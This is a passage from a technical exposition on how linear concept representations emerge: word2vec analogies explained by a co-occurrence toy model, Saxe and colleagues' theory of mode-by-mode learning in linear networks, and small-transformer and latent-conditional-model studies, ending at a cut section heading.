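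Recovering the individual factors from the mixture without labels is harder, because many mixtures reproduce the same representations. The method in *Concept Component Analysis* therefore also assumes that only a few concepts are active in any context. Across models from the Pythia, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families, its best variant's features correlate at about 0.70 to 0.80 with the outputs of supervised probes on the same 27 pairs, compared with about 0.60 to 0.70 for sparse autoencoders. On 113 classification datasets with few training examples, the method often scores higher than sparse autoencoders, but the differences are not statistically significant.

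The step from combinations to separate factors depends on the strong condition that the context alone leaves almost no uncertainty about any latent. A context that specifies only "red" doesn't meet this condition. Neither does "The ruler of a kingdom is a", an example from Jiang and colleagues, because the next word could be "king" or "queen".

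## Word pairs: how co-occurrence counts produce attribute directions

In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues released word2vec, a small linear network that learns one vector per word only from which words occur near each other in text. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" often gives a result closer to "queen" than to any other word, excluding the three used in the calculation. Word pairs that differ by the same change of meaning, such as male to female, therefore have roughly parallel difference vectors, although the training objective does not reward this. Korchinski and colleagues explain the parallel differences with a toy model whose embeddings we can work out by hand.

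### A language made of attributes

Each word in the model is a string of d binary attributes, such as royal or common, masculine or feminine, and noun or adjective. Each attribute is +1 or −1, and each of the 2^d possible strings is one word. The embedding algorithm receives only the frequencies of words and word pairs, not their attributes, so every word is a composite token.

Let P(i) be the probability of word i, and P(i, j) the probability that words i and j occur together within a short stretch of text. Their co-occurrence ratio is

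M(i, j) = P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))

A ratio of 1 means the pair occurs exactly as often as expected by chance. The logarithm of the ratio is the pointwise mutual information (PMI), which is positive for pairs that occur more often than that and negative for pairs that occur less often.

As with the pairs of coloured shapes earlier, each attribute acts independently and contributes one factor to the product M(i, j). If the two values of an attribute are equally common, its factor is 1 + s when the words share a value and 1 − s when they differ. The attribute's strength, s, lies between 0 and 1. Attributes with a rare value need slightly different factors to keep the probabilities consistent. For example, if one word in five is royal and s is 0.8, two royal words co-occur at 1.8 times the chance rate, a royal and a non-royal word at 0.8 times, and two non-royal words at 1.05 times.

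Two attributes are enough for an analogy. Suppose that royalty has strength 0.5, gender has strength 0.2, and all values are equally common. King and queen share royalty but differ in gender, so their ratio is 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2. The full matrix M is:

| | king | queen | man | woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **king** | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| **queen** | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| **man** | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
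| **woman** | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

### From products to patterns

An embedding with K dimensions should make the inner product of any two word vectors as close as possible to their entry in M. The eigenvectors of M give the best least-squares solution. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per word, that is only rescaled when multiplied by M, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. We take the K eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, scale each to length 1, and multiply it by the square root of its eigenvalue. Each word's vector consists of its K entries in these scaled eigenvectors.

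The product form makes these eigenvectors easy to find. The gender terms form a small matrix with 1.2 on the diagonal and 0.8 off it. The upper left and lower right quarters of M are this matrix times 1.5, and the other two quarters are this matrix times 0.5. M is therefore the Kronecker product of two small matrices, which means that each entry of one is multiplied by a full copy of the other. Here the copied matrix is the gender matrix, and the other has 1.5 on the diagonal and 0.5 off it. The eigenvectors of M are products of the eigenvectors of these two matrices, and its eigenvalues are products of their eigenvalues.

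Each small matrix has two eigenvectors, (1, 1) with eigenvalue 2 and (1, −1) with eigenvalue 2s. The eigenvalues are 2 and 1 for royalty, and 2 and 0.4 for gender. Choosing one eigenvector from each matrix gives four patterns. The last column shows what happens to them when we take the logarithm of every entry of M.

| Pattern | king | queen | man | woman | Eigenvalue in M | Eigenvalue in log M |
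|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | + | + | + | + | 4 | −0.66 |
| Royalty | + | + | − | − | 2 | 2.20 |
| Gender | + | − | + | − | 0.8 | 0.81 |
| Interaction | + | − | − | + | 0.4 | 0 |

We can now add dimensions to the embedding of M one at a time. With K = 2, the embedding has the constant and royalty patterns. King and queen are both (1, 0.71), man and woman are both (1, −0.71), and king − man + woman equals the vector that king and queen share. The third dimension is 0.45 for the masculine words and −0.45 for the feminine ones, which separates king from queen and makes the sum exactly equal to queen.

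The four-dimensional embedding reproduces M exactly, but its fourth dimension makes the analogy fail. That dimension encodes the interaction, and its value is 0.32 for king and woman and −0.32 for queen and man. In this dimension, king − man + woman comes to 0.95, far from queen's −0.32. Across all four dimensions, the squared distance from this sum is 1.6 to queen and 1.2 to king, so the nearest word is king unless we exclude the words used in the sum.

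The same calculation works for any number of symmetric attributes. An embedding that exactly reproduces M solves an analogy over two attributes only if both have a strength below 1/3.

The logarithm removes the problem because it turns products into sums. Here 1.8 × 0.4 and 1.2 × 0.6 are both 0.72, so log 1.8 + log 0.4 equals log 1.2 + log 0.6. The interaction's eigenvalue is therefore exactly zero, and only royalty and gender distinguish the words. King becomes (0.74, 0.45), queen (0.74, −0.45), man (−0.74, 0.45) and woman (−0.74, −0.45), so king − man + woman is exactly queen. The constant pattern has a negative eigenvalue, which inner products of real vectors cannot reproduce, but it can be left out because it is the same for every word.

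For d attributes, write a and b for the two words' values of attribute k. The logarithm of that attribute's term can always take the form

δₖ + ηₖ(a + b) + γₖab

because three numbers are enough to fit its three possible values. Adding these expressions over the attributes never multiplies one attribute by another. Every eigenvector of log M with a nonzero eigenvalue is therefore a constant plus a weighted sum of attributes, and so is every coordinate of the embedding. Two words that differ only in gender differ by the same vector whatever their other attributes are. This holds for any strengths and also when some values are rare.

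Eight attributes give 256 words. The matrix M has 256 nonzero eigenvalues and gives a joint representation, while log M has at most nine and gives a factored one.

### Adding dimensions in simulation and on Wikipedia

Korchinski and colleagues simulate this eight-attribute language 50 times, drawing the strengths at random between 0 and 1. They count an analogy as solved if the right word is the nearest of all 256 words, including the three input words. With log M, accuracy is 100 per cent with eight or more dimensions. With M, accuracy typically peaks below 100 per cent and then falls as dimensions are added.

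Adding a third attribute shows why M does badly even at moderate K. Suppose the four words also have plural forms, and number has a strength of 0.05. The eigenvalues of M are then 8 times the product of the strengths involved, which gives 4 for royalty, 1.6 for gender, 0.8 for the interaction of royalty with gender, and 0.4 for number. Any embedding that includes number must therefore include the interaction first. If the strengths are almost equal, all single attributes come before all interactions. M therefore reaches perfect accuracy at nine dimensions, one for the constant and eight for the attributes, in a version of the simulation with strengths very close to 0.5.

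For real text, Korchinski and colleagues use the co-occurrence counts of 10,000 words in Wikipedia and the analogy benchmark of Mikolov and colleagues. The benchmark has 19,544 items, such as "hand is to hands as rat is to rats", which they sort into 13 families. They add 0.01 to every ratio before taking logarithms, because many word pairs never occur together and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Here too, log M gives higher accuracy than M, and its accuracy levels off at high dimension. Different families become solvable at different dimensions, as they do in the model when attributes differ in strength. The comparison is indirect because it does not assign attribute strings to real words or check that the attributes' effects multiply.

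Real counts are noisy, so the simulations also multiply each pair's probability by a random factor, which adds noise to log M. The attribute eigenvalues grow in proportion to the number of words, but the largest noise eigenvalue grows only with its square root. With 256 words and noise of standard deviation 1, the largest noise eigenvalue is about 32, while an attribute of strength 0.5 has an eigenvalue of about 141. Accuracy stays excellent at this noise level if K is not too large. Each dimension beyond the attributes adds only noise, and accuracy breaks down when K is on the order of 2^(d/2) divided by the noise level, or about 16 in this case.

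To test the effect of gaps in the vocabulary, Korchinski and colleagues start with the 4,096 words given by 12 attributes and keep a random 15 per cent, about 614. This removes more than 97 per cent of the matrix's entries. Accuracy is still excellent with 12 or more dimensions, even with some noise.

Without noise, pruning cannot break the analogies in log M, because every remaining entry is still the same sum over attributes. The simulation is informative about noise and about small K, where it matters that the attribute eigenvalues stay large. It assumes that words go missing at random, but the gaps in a real vocabulary have a pattern. For example, there are many royal nouns but hardly any royal prepositions.

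### Removing the pairs that make up the analogy

In 2020 Hsiao-Yu Chiang and colleagues tested whether the gender direction comes from sentences that mention kings and queens together, or men and women. They deleted such pairs from the training text and found that the analogies survived. Under the attribute model, this happens because a pair such as king and queen supplies only one entry in each word's row of the matrix, and every other gendered word also carries information about gender.

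The four-word example shows some of this robustness. If we reset the log M entries for king–queen and man–woman to zero, as though these pairs occurred at the chance rate, the royalty eigenvalue changes from 2.20 to 2.01 and the gender eigenvalue from 0.81 to 0.99. The interaction eigenvalue is no longer zero, but it is only 0.18, and a two-dimensional embedding still solves the analogy exactly. In a large vocabulary, the change is much smaller relative to the attribute eigenvalues, because those eigenvalues grow with the number of words while each row still loses only one entry.

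In the eight-attribute simulation, accuracy reaches 100 per cent at eight dimensions whether the deleted pairs belong to the strongest attribute or the weakest. On Wikipedia, deleting a family's own pairs lowers that family's accuracy only slightly. In both cases, though, the analogies eventually fail at high dimension.

### Two earlier explanations

An older account starts from ratios of conditional probabilities. It postulates that for any context word, such as "throne",

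p(throne | king) / p(throne | queen) ≈ p(throne | man) / p(throne | woman)

Taking logarithms turns each side into a difference of two PMI values. If the relation holds exactly for every context word, the rows of the PMI matrix for the four words form a parallelogram. Their embeddings do too, if they use the full rank of the matrix. Korchinski and colleagues object that the argument leaves open how good the approximation has to be, how many dimensions the embedding needs, and which analogies appear first.

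The postulate follows from the attribute model. "King" and "queen" differ only in gender, so all the other terms cancel in the ratio of their co-occurrence probabilities. With a gender strength of 0.2, a masculine context word is 1.2/0.8 = 1.5 times as likely near "king" as near "queen", and also 1.5 times as likely near "man" as near "woman". But the model is stricter than the postulate, because it gives "beard" and "duke" the same factor of 1.5 if both count as masculine. Real text is unlikely to be so uniform.

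The other account, *RAND-WALK* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2015), places words in a continuous space. A random walk through this space of latent vectors generates text, and words that are close together in the space tend to co-occur. If the word vectors point evenly in all directions, their inner products match the PMI, and the errors in the ratio relation stay limited. This gives a reason why low-dimensional embeddings can support analogies.

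Korchinski and colleagues object that perfect evenness would give the PMI matrix d equal eigenvalues, whereas the eigenvalues measured on Wikipedia vary widely. They also find it implausible that the geometry of the space of meanings would be unrelated to analogies, since the top eigenvectors of real co-occurrence matrices have recognisable meanings that correlate with analogy relations.

The first objection counts against perfectly even dispersion, but Arora and colleagues claim only that the vectors are "fairly uniformly dispersed" and report experiments that support this. The attribute model does not predict a broad spectrum by itself either. It would also have d equal eigenvalues if the attributes had equal strengths, and the simulations produce a broad spectrum because they draw unequal strengths. The second objection is more serious, because evenly scattered vectors give no reason for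 any particular direction to represent gender or number.

### What word2vec learns in practice

So far we have obtained embeddings by factorising a matrix, but word2vec learns them by gradient descent. In 2014 Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg showed that its loss is lowest when the inner products equal the PMI. That solution needs as many dimensions as the rank of the PMI matrix, but in practice word2vec uses a few hundred dimensions for many thousands of words.

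The obvious shortcut of factorising the PMI matrix directly, by computing its best low-dimensional approximation, produces word vectors that are much worse at analogies than word2vec's. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, compared the methods on two billion words of Wikipedia, with a 10,000-word vocabulary and 200 dimensions. Word2vec solved 68.0 per cent of the benchmark analogies, while direct factorisation solved 8.4 per cent. Replacing negative PMI values with zero, a common remedy, raised the latter score to 50.6 per cent.

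The logarithm that makes the toy model work also causes a problem with rare pairs. As a pair becomes very rare, its PMI approaches minus infinity, and a least-squares fit uses its dimensions to represent pairs that almost never occur. The toy model avoids this because strengths below 1 keep every ratio above zero.

Karkada and colleagues replace word2vec's loss by an approximation that holds when inner products are small, give each word one vector instead of separate centre and context vectors, and choose convenient weights for the word pairs. Gradient descent then amounts to factorising

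M* = 2(M − 1) / (M + 1)

M* is close to log M when M is near 1, but it always stays between −2 and 2, which avoids the logarithm's problem with rare pairs. Factorising M* solved 66.3 per cent of the analogies, almost as many as word2vec. In the four-word example, M* removes nearly all of the interaction, reducing its eigenvalue from 0.4 to 0.03, while royalty and gender keep eigenvalues of 2.11 and 0.75. During training, the model learns the eigenvectors of M* one after another, in descending order of eigenvalue.

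In the toy model, each attribute has its own eigenvector if the values are equally common and the attributes differ in strength. The eigenvectors of real text are less tidy. On Wikipedia, the first three correspond to the topics of biography, government and geography. A grammatical relation such as "went" against "going" has no single eigenvector. Its difference vectors draw mainly on a handful of the leading eigenvectors, many of them related to history or change over time.

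These difference vectors share a direction. Karkada and colleagues computed the Gram matrix of the difference vectors for about 30 word pairs of one relation. If all the differences were identical, as in the noiseless attribute model, this matrix would have one nonzero eigenvalue. They found one large eigenvalue above a bulk of smaller ones that look like random noise. As dimensions are added, the large eigenvalue first grows and then shrinks relative to the noise, much as in the noisy simulations. Accuracy does not always fall when this ratio does, because embeddings also move further apart in more dimensions. The right answer can therefore remain the embedding nearest the sum even as the sum gets further from it.

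### Months, years and places

Binary attributes produce parallelograms, but some factors have values with an order. Suppose the matrix for the four seasons has entries of 0.6 for a season with itself, 0 for neighbouring seasons and −0.6 for opposite ones. This matrix has only two nonzero eigenvalues, both 1.2, and their eigenvectors place the seasons at the corners of a square in the order of the year. If all pairs of different seasons had the same entry instead, there would be three equal eigenvalues and the seasons would form a tetrahedron. The co-occurrence statistics therefore determine how the four values are arranged.

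In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) develop this idea for continuous factors such as time and place. They assume that how often two words occur together, relative to chance, depends only on the distance between them on the calendar, timeline or map. For a cycle such as the months, the eigenvectors of the matrix of these co-occurrence values are sine and cosine waves. The slowest pair of waves arranges the months in a circle, and faster waves add ripples. Historical years form an open curve.

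A linear probe can still recover the date from such a curve, because a weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line. The approximation improves as the embedding includes higher-frequency waves.

The predicted shapes appear in embeddings of 25,000 Wikipedia words, with deviations where the assumption fails. For example, the curve of historical years has kinks at the two world wars, which Wikipedia covers far more heavily than the years around them. In a version of the deletion test, Karkada and colleagues reset all the month–month entries to zero, and a 1,000-dimensional embedding still put the months in a circle in the right order. The season also affects words such as "ski" and "beach", and adding ten strongly seasonal words to the months was enough to recover the circle, while adding the number words from "one" to "seventeen" was not.

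### Context, word order and depth

Factorising a matrix of word pairs gives each word one vector for all its uses, so "bank" has the same vector in a sentence about rivers and in one about loans. In the Wikipedia embeddings, "May" doesn't fit the pattern of the other months because it is also a verb, so Karkada and colleagues left it out when they computed the principal components. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) moves closer to a language model by giving each context, as well as each word, its own learned vector. It treats this as a tractable abstraction and doesn't include an architecture that computes a context's vector from its words.

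The counts also discard word order. They come from a window that extends equally far to the left and right, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contribute the same pairs.

Finally, a fixed table of embeddings has no layers that could revise a vector. Karkada and colleagues compared their predictions with the internal vectors of Gemma 2 2B, a transformer with two billion parameters, and found similar circles, curves and maps. Some of the differences come from how the model splits text into tokens. It splits years into single digits, for example, so 1735 and 1835 have more similar vectors than the theory predicts. For the American states, Karkada and colleagues left out the largest component because it mainly separated names with two tokens, such as "New York", from the rest. Unlike a fixed table, the transformer can also use context. When the prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the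 arrangement of the twelve months becomes more circular from layer to layer.

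## Items and attributes: what MLPs learn, and in what order

A network can also learn concepts from facts about single items, for example that a canary can fly. The input is a one-hot encoding of the item, and the target is a list of its attributes or related items.

### Three early networks

Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, trained an MLP on two family trees with the same structure, one English and one Italian. Each tree has twelve people. Twelve relations, such as father, wife and aunt, give 104 facts. Given a person and a relation, the network has to switch on the output unit of everyone who fits, such as both of Colin's aunts for Colin and "aunt".

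The input has 24 units for the people and 12 for the relations. The people units feed into six hidden units, and the relation units feed into another six. Both groups of hidden units feed into a layer of 12 units, followed by a layer of 6 and an output layer with one unit for each of the 24 people. Every unit squashes its total input to a number between 0 and 1.

Hinton trained the network on 100 of the facts for 1,500 passes. After every update, he shrank all weights by 0.2 per cent, so that only weights that kept reducing the error stayed large. He then used the 24 incoming weights of each of the six person units to interpret what it encoded. One unit mainly separated the English from the Italians. Another encoded generation, with intermediate activity for the middle generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. None of these attributes appears explicitly in the input or the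 target. Most of the other units did not encode nationality, so each English person had a vector similar to their Italian counterpart's.

No unit encoded the person's sex. Hinton's explanation is that the relation already determines the sex of the answer (an aunt is always female, a father always male), so the first person's sex adds no information. One of the six relation units did encode the sex of the answer. The network represented the attributes that helped its predictions, not every attribute a person would list.

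In one run, the network got all four facts left out of training right, and in a second run it got three. That is only eight answers, and the interpretation of the units relies on inspecting the weights by eye.

Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, used word order instead of explicit facts. His network read a stream of two- and three-word sentences one word at a time, with each word encoded as a one-hot vector, and predicted the next word. Its hidden layer received the current word and its own previous activity, so the hidden vector also depended on earlier words.

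Elman analyzed these vectors with hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly joins the most similar vectors or groups until they form a tree. The groups matched nouns and verbs, with subclasses such as animate nouns and transitive verbs. Clustering produces a tree from any vectors, even random ones, so the evidence is the match with known word classes. The words that can follow a given word serve as its attributes here. For example, two transitive verbs are similar because the same objects can follow them.

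Rumelhart and Todd (1993) returned to explicit facts, with eight living things, four relations and 36 possible completions. Given "robin can", the network should output "grow", "move" and "fly" together. In 2004, Rogers and McClelland followed the hidden layer of a similar nonlinear network during training. The layer separated animals from plants first, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and individual items last. Jones and McClelland, in *Extending a Mathematical Theory of the Emergence of Knowledge from the Experience*, later turned Rumelhart and Todd's facts into sentences for a transformer.

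### Breaking a table of facts into modes

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, explain this order with a network simple enough to solve exactly. The network multiplies a one-hot item by a matrix W₁ to get a hidden vector, then multiplies that vector by a matrix W₂ to get the predicted attributes. Because it applies no nonlinear function between the two steps, a single matrix could make the same predictions, but having two changes how the network learns.

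Saxe and colleagues use a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose as their example. Suppose the four items have these seven properties:

| | grow | move | roots | fly | swim | bark | petals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **canary** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **salmon** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **oak** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **rose** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The singular value decomposition writes such a table as a sum of modes:

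table = s₁v₁u₁ᵀ + s₂v₂u₂ᵀ + …

Each mode pairs a pattern over items, v, with a pattern over properties, u. Both patterns have length 1, and the patterns of different modes are perpendicular. The singular value s is the strength of the mode. This table has four modes:

| Mode | canary | salmon | oak | rose | Main properties | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common to all | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | grow | 2.65 |
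| Animal against plant | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | move, roots | 1.73 |
| Bird against fish | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 0 | fly, swim | 1 |
| Tree against flower | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 | bark, petals | 1 |

We can find the strengths by counting shared properties. The canary has three properties, and shares two of them with the salmon and one with each plant. The squared singular value is therefore 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3 for the contrast between animals and plants, and 3 − 2 = 1 for the contrast between bird and fish. If the plants had no property in common, the contrast between animals and plants would be replaced by one mode for the two animals and a separate mode for each plant.

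### Why strong modes come first

Suppose that all the weights start small. In each mode, W₁ has some strength p, which measures how strongly the item pattern drives the hidden layer, and W₂ has some strength q, which measures how strongly the hidden layer drives the property pattern. The strength of the mode in the whole network is a = pq. Gradient descent on the squared error changes each layer in proportion to the strength of the other:

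τ dp/dt = q(s − a) and τ dq/dt = p(s − a)

Here t counts passes through the data, and τ is a constant that shrinks as the learning rate rises. If p and q start equal they stay equal, and the two equations combine into

da/dt = 2a(s − a)/τ

Growth is slow at first because a is small, and slow again at the end because a is close to s. The result is an S-shaped curve:

a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

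where a₀ is the starting strength. To rise from a tiny value ε to within ε of s, a mode needs a time of (τ/s) ln(s/ε). Apart from the slowly varying logarithm, learning time is inversely proportional to the singular value.

With a starting strength of 0.001, the mode common to all four items reaches half its final strength at 1.5τ, the animal-versus-plant mode at 2.2τ, and the two narrower modes at 3.5τ. In a network with a single matrix, every mode follows s(1 − e^(−t/τ)) and reaches half strength at 0.69τ. The order therefore depends on both the uneven table and having two layers.

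The delay between modes produces temporary errors. The final prediction that a salmon can fly is 0, the sum of 0.25 from the common mode, 0.25 from the mode that separates animals from plants, and −0.5 from the mode that separates birds from fish. The network learns the two positive parts first, so the prediction climbs to about 0.38 at 2.6τ before falling back to 0, even though no example in the data pairs the salmon with flying. At the peak, the network has learned that some animals fly but cannot yet tell birds from fish. With a single matrix, the three parts grow at the same rate and cancel throughout training.

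The hidden layer follows the same schedule. Up to a rotation, the coordinate of item i on a mode is √a vᵢ, so canary and salmon have almost the same hidden vector until the bird–fish mode grows. This affects how the network generalizes a new fact. Suppose it learns that the canary is warm-blooded by adjusting only the weights from the hidden layer to this new property. Saxe and colleagues show that the prediction for another item equals the inner product of its hidden vector with the canary's, divided by the squared length of the canary's vector. When only the common mode exists, the prediction is 1 for all four items. Once animals and plants have separated, it is still 1 for the salmon but 0.21 for the oak and the rose. At the end of training, it is 0.37 for the salmon and 0.14 for the plants.

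### Broad distinctions are not always first

The theory does not require hierarchical data, so we can apply it to the eight coloured shapes. It predicts that a network learns a distinction early if that distinction accounts for much of the table. If the target lists the colour and shape of each token, the squared singular value is 6 for the common mode, 4 for colour and 2 for each of the three shape modes. The network learns colour before shape because four items share each colour and only two share each shape. The three interactions of colour with shape have strength zero, so a network that starts from small weights never learns them, and its hidden layer is factored. If every token had its own label instead of a list of attributes, all eight modes would be equally strong, and the theory would predict no order of learning.

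A narrower distinction can even be stronger than a broad one. In the table of living things, canary and salmon share two properties, while canary and oak share one. If every pair of the four items shared the same number of properties, the distinction between animal and plant would be exactly as strong as the one between bird and fish. If the two animals shared fewer properties than an animal and a plant, the animal-plant distinction would be weaker. Saxe and colleagues construct larger hierarchies in which the strongest modes belong to a middle level, such as bird, or to the lowest level. They suggest that a strongest middle level may explain why people often find "bird" easier to learn and use than "animal" or "robin".

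In noisy data, a weak category may never be learned. Saxe and colleagues consider a group of items that have certain features with probability p, against a background rate of q. The outcome depends on

C = (p − q)² / (q(1 − q)) × (items in category × features in category) / √(all items × all features)

If C is 1 or less, the network doesn't learn the category at all. This threshold is quite low. Among 1,000 items and 1,600 features, a category of 40 items and 40 features has a C of about 1.26 when the first factor is 1.

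### What a nonlinear hidden layer changes

A linear network can store any table of facts about one-hot items, but it fails when the answer depends on how two inputs combine. In Hinton's English family, Victoria is the sister of Arthur and the wife of James. A weighted sum of person and relation gives Victoria a score with one part for the person and one for the relation, so

score(Arthur, sister) + score(James, wife) = score(Arthur, wife) + score(James, sister)

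Both cases on the left should select Victoria, and neither on the right should, because Arthur's wife is Margaret and James's sister is Jennifer. No threshold can separate the two sides, for the same reason that no linear probe can read "red circle or blue square" from a factored code. The network needs a nonlinear hidden layer that responds to particular pairs of person and relation.

Nonlinear units also change how we can interpret the hidden layer. In a linear network, the next layer's weights can undo a rotation of the hidden vectors and leave the predictions unchanged, so there is no reason to expect a distinction such as animal versus plant to line up with a single unit. If each unit is squashed separately, the next layer's weights generally can't undo a rotation applied before the squashing. Individual units can then have meanings, as some of Hinton's did, but they don't always.

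The exact formula no longer applies either. In a linear network that starts from small weights, each mode grows independently of the others. In a nonlinear network, a weight change affects items differently, and growth in one mode can alter the others. The main evidence that the broad order still holds is the 2004 simulation by Rogers and McClelland. Saxe and colleagues compare a plot of its hidden vectors with one derived from their theory for a different hierarchical dataset, and the two branch similarly. The comparison is visual and does not test the predicted learning times.

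Even for linear networks, the theory assumes a low learning rate, nearly uncorrelated inputs and small initial weights. One-hot items seen equally often meet the condition on the inputs. The size of the initial weights affects whether two networks learn similar representations. In simulations by Saxe and colleagues, two networks that started from small weights ended with nearly identical Gram matrices, although their individual units differed. Two that started from large weights learned the same input–output map but ended with different Gram matrices. Saxe and colleagues also list abilities the linear theory doesn't cover, including context-dependent computation and binding items to roles in an event.

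### Tests in small transformers

Jones and McClelland asked whether a transformer trained to predict the next token learns in the order that the linear theory predicts. They turned Rumelhart and Todd's facts into 92 sentences, each with an item, a relation and one completion, such as "robin can fly". The input vocabulary has 12 tokens and the output vocabulary 36. "Robin can" has three correct completions, each with probability 1/3, so the loss cannot reach zero. The minimum total loss over all the sentences is about 103, or 1.12 per sentence.

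The transformer has one layer with a single attention head. It first quickly learned which completions fit each relation and how common they are, while ignoring the item. It then learned more slowly to use the item as well. Jones and McClelland measured progress by computing the modes of the item–completion table and tracking the strength of each in the network's output.

Broad categories did come first. The average predictions for plants and animals moved apart before those for trees and flowers, and the individual trees separated last. Stronger modes rose earlier and more steeply, as in the linear theory. One mode cut across the hierarchy, because three of the four pairs of related items contain a red and a yellow member. It was weaker than the modes separating birds from fish and trees from flowers.

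The transformer also made a temporary error like the one about the flying salmon. The pine is the only plant in the data without leaves. The predicted probability of "leaves" after "pine has" rose at first, then started to fall when the mode that separates pine from oak began to grow.

This is a mild test of the theory, because the trained transformer was close to linear. Attention stayed evenly split between the item and the relation, and the MLP layer did not contribute. Information about the item passed through four weight matrices in a row, and the only nonlinear steps were normalisation and the softmax. The task required nothing more, because a completion such as "fly" fits only one relation. The network can therefore add evidence from the item to evidence from the relation, and the problem with Victoria never arises. Still, the results show that the order stays the same with a different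 loss function and extra matrices.

Jones and McClelland also compared the eight item embeddings with those of the same words in ten pretrained language models. The similarity matrices had an average correlation of 0.73. Because the language models were already trained, this comparison doesn't show the order in which they learned.

*Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* tests the order of learning on nested word categories. Each sentence has one word from each of the categories M, N, P and Q, in that order, plus a filler word at the start or end. Each category has 40 words. N, P and Q each divide into halves of 20, and a sentence takes its N, P and Q words from matching halves. The halves of P and Q divide again into quarters of 10, and a word from one quarter of P is followed only by words from the matching quarter of Q. This gives 320,000 sentences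 before the filler is added, and 95 per cent of them went into training.

The study reduced the embeddings of the P and Q words from one run to two dimensions and found that P and Q had formed separate clusters by step 24,000, their halves by step 69,000 and their quarters by step 134,000. In the predictions of the study's 100 models on sentences absent from training, the total probability of the correct category rose first, followed by that of the correct half and the correct quarter. The result was the same for six grammars that ordered the word categories differently, with ten models trained on each.

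The order of these probability curves is partly guaranteed, because each quarter is contained in its half and each half in its category, so the total for the category can never be lower than the other two. The ranking of individual words is better evidence of the order of learning. In one model at step 15,000, the 40 words ranked highest after a word from the first quarter of P were exactly the 40 words of Q, but words from different quarters of Q were mixed together. Some words that never followed such a context in training ranked above words that did. The model had learned that a word from Q comes next, but not which part of Q it comes from. This rules out the possibility that it learned the narrow categories first and then merged them.

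In the linear theory, the nesting alone would not produce this order. If the P word were the only input, the table of P words against Q words would consist of four separate, equally strong blocks. Its singular values would all be equal, so the model would learn the halves of Q at the same time as the quarters. But the input also includes the N word, which predicts the half and not the quarter. The model may learn the halves first because two earlier words predict the half and only one predicts the quarter. Training on a grammar in which N predicts nothing about Q would test this explanation.

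## Predicting a token from partly known concepts

The networks in the previous section mostly learned from explicit facts about items. A language model usually has to predict the next word from a context that settles only some of that word's properties. After "The ruler of a kingdom is a", for example, the next word should name a royal adult, who could be male or female. In 2024, Jiang and colleagues introduced a toy model of this situation, the latent conditional model. They use it to argue that concepts become linear partly because of the probabilities a network has to match and partly because of how gradient descent treats words that cannot come next.

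### Eight tokens and 27 contexts

The model has m binary concepts, and each token stands for one complete setting of all of them. With three concepts (royal or not, female or male, young or adult), there are 2³ = 8 tokens:

| | adult male | adult female | young male | young female |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **royal** | king | queen | prince | princess |
| **not royal** | man | woman | boy | girl |

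A context either fixes each of the three concepts at one of its two values or leaves it open, which gives 3³ = 27 contexts. Eight of them fix all three concepts, 12 leave one open, six leave two open, and one leaves all three open. The sentence about the ruler fixes "royal" and "adult" and leaves gender open. Any other sentence that fixes only those two values counts as the same context, whatever its wording.

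A context rules out some tokens without changing the relative frequencies of the rest. If the generator produces "king" twice as often as "queen", the correct prediction after the sentence about the ruler is 2/3 for "king", 1/3 for "queen" and 0 for the other six tokens. This holds even if the concepts are correlated.

Jiang and colleagues encode contexts and tokens as one-hot vectors and train a network that consists of two lookup tables, with no layers in between. One table holds a vector f for each context, and the other holds a vector g for each token. The softmax of their inner products gives the predictions. With 27 contexts, 8 tokens and three-dimensional vectors, the network has (27 + 8) × 3 = 105 parameters to train.

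Gender has a linear representation among the tokens if queen − king, woman − man, princess − prince and girl − boy all point the same way. The corresponding differences among contexts are between pairs that fix opposite genders and agree on everything else. The representation is "matched" if the token differences also point the same way as the context differences.

### Matching the odds

Suppose that gender is independent of the other two concepts. In any context d that leaves gender open, the odds of "queen" against "king" should then equal the overall odds of female against male, and so should the odds of "woman" against "man". The softmax makes log-odds equal to inner products, so

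f(d) · (g(queen) − g(king)) = f(d) · (g(woman) − g(man)) = log [p(female) / p(male)]

The earlier argument for the coloured shapes then shows that the four gender differences have the same projection onto the space spanned by the contexts that leave gender open. This is a stronger result than parallel projections, because the projections match in length as well as direction.

This theorem may not fully describe contexts that specify a gender, because they may point partly outside this space and the proof discards whatever lies outside it. If the two genders are equally common, the log-odds are 0 and the shared projection is the zero vector, so the theorem gives gender no direction. The theorem also assumes that after a context that fixes "royal", the network keeps the odds between "woman" and "man" at the overall gender odds. The training data do not determine those odds, because both words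 have probability zero after such a context.

For correlated concepts, Jiang and colleagues prove a weaker result. If gender depends directly on k other concepts, its difference vectors, projected onto a similar space, lie in at most 2ᵏ dimensions. With three such neighbours the limit is eight dimensions, which does not restrict a network that has only seven dimensions. But in their simulations, even correlated concepts became almost perfectly linear. The odds alone do not explain this, so Jiang and colleagues looked for another cause in the training process.

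### Pushing impossible tokens towards zero

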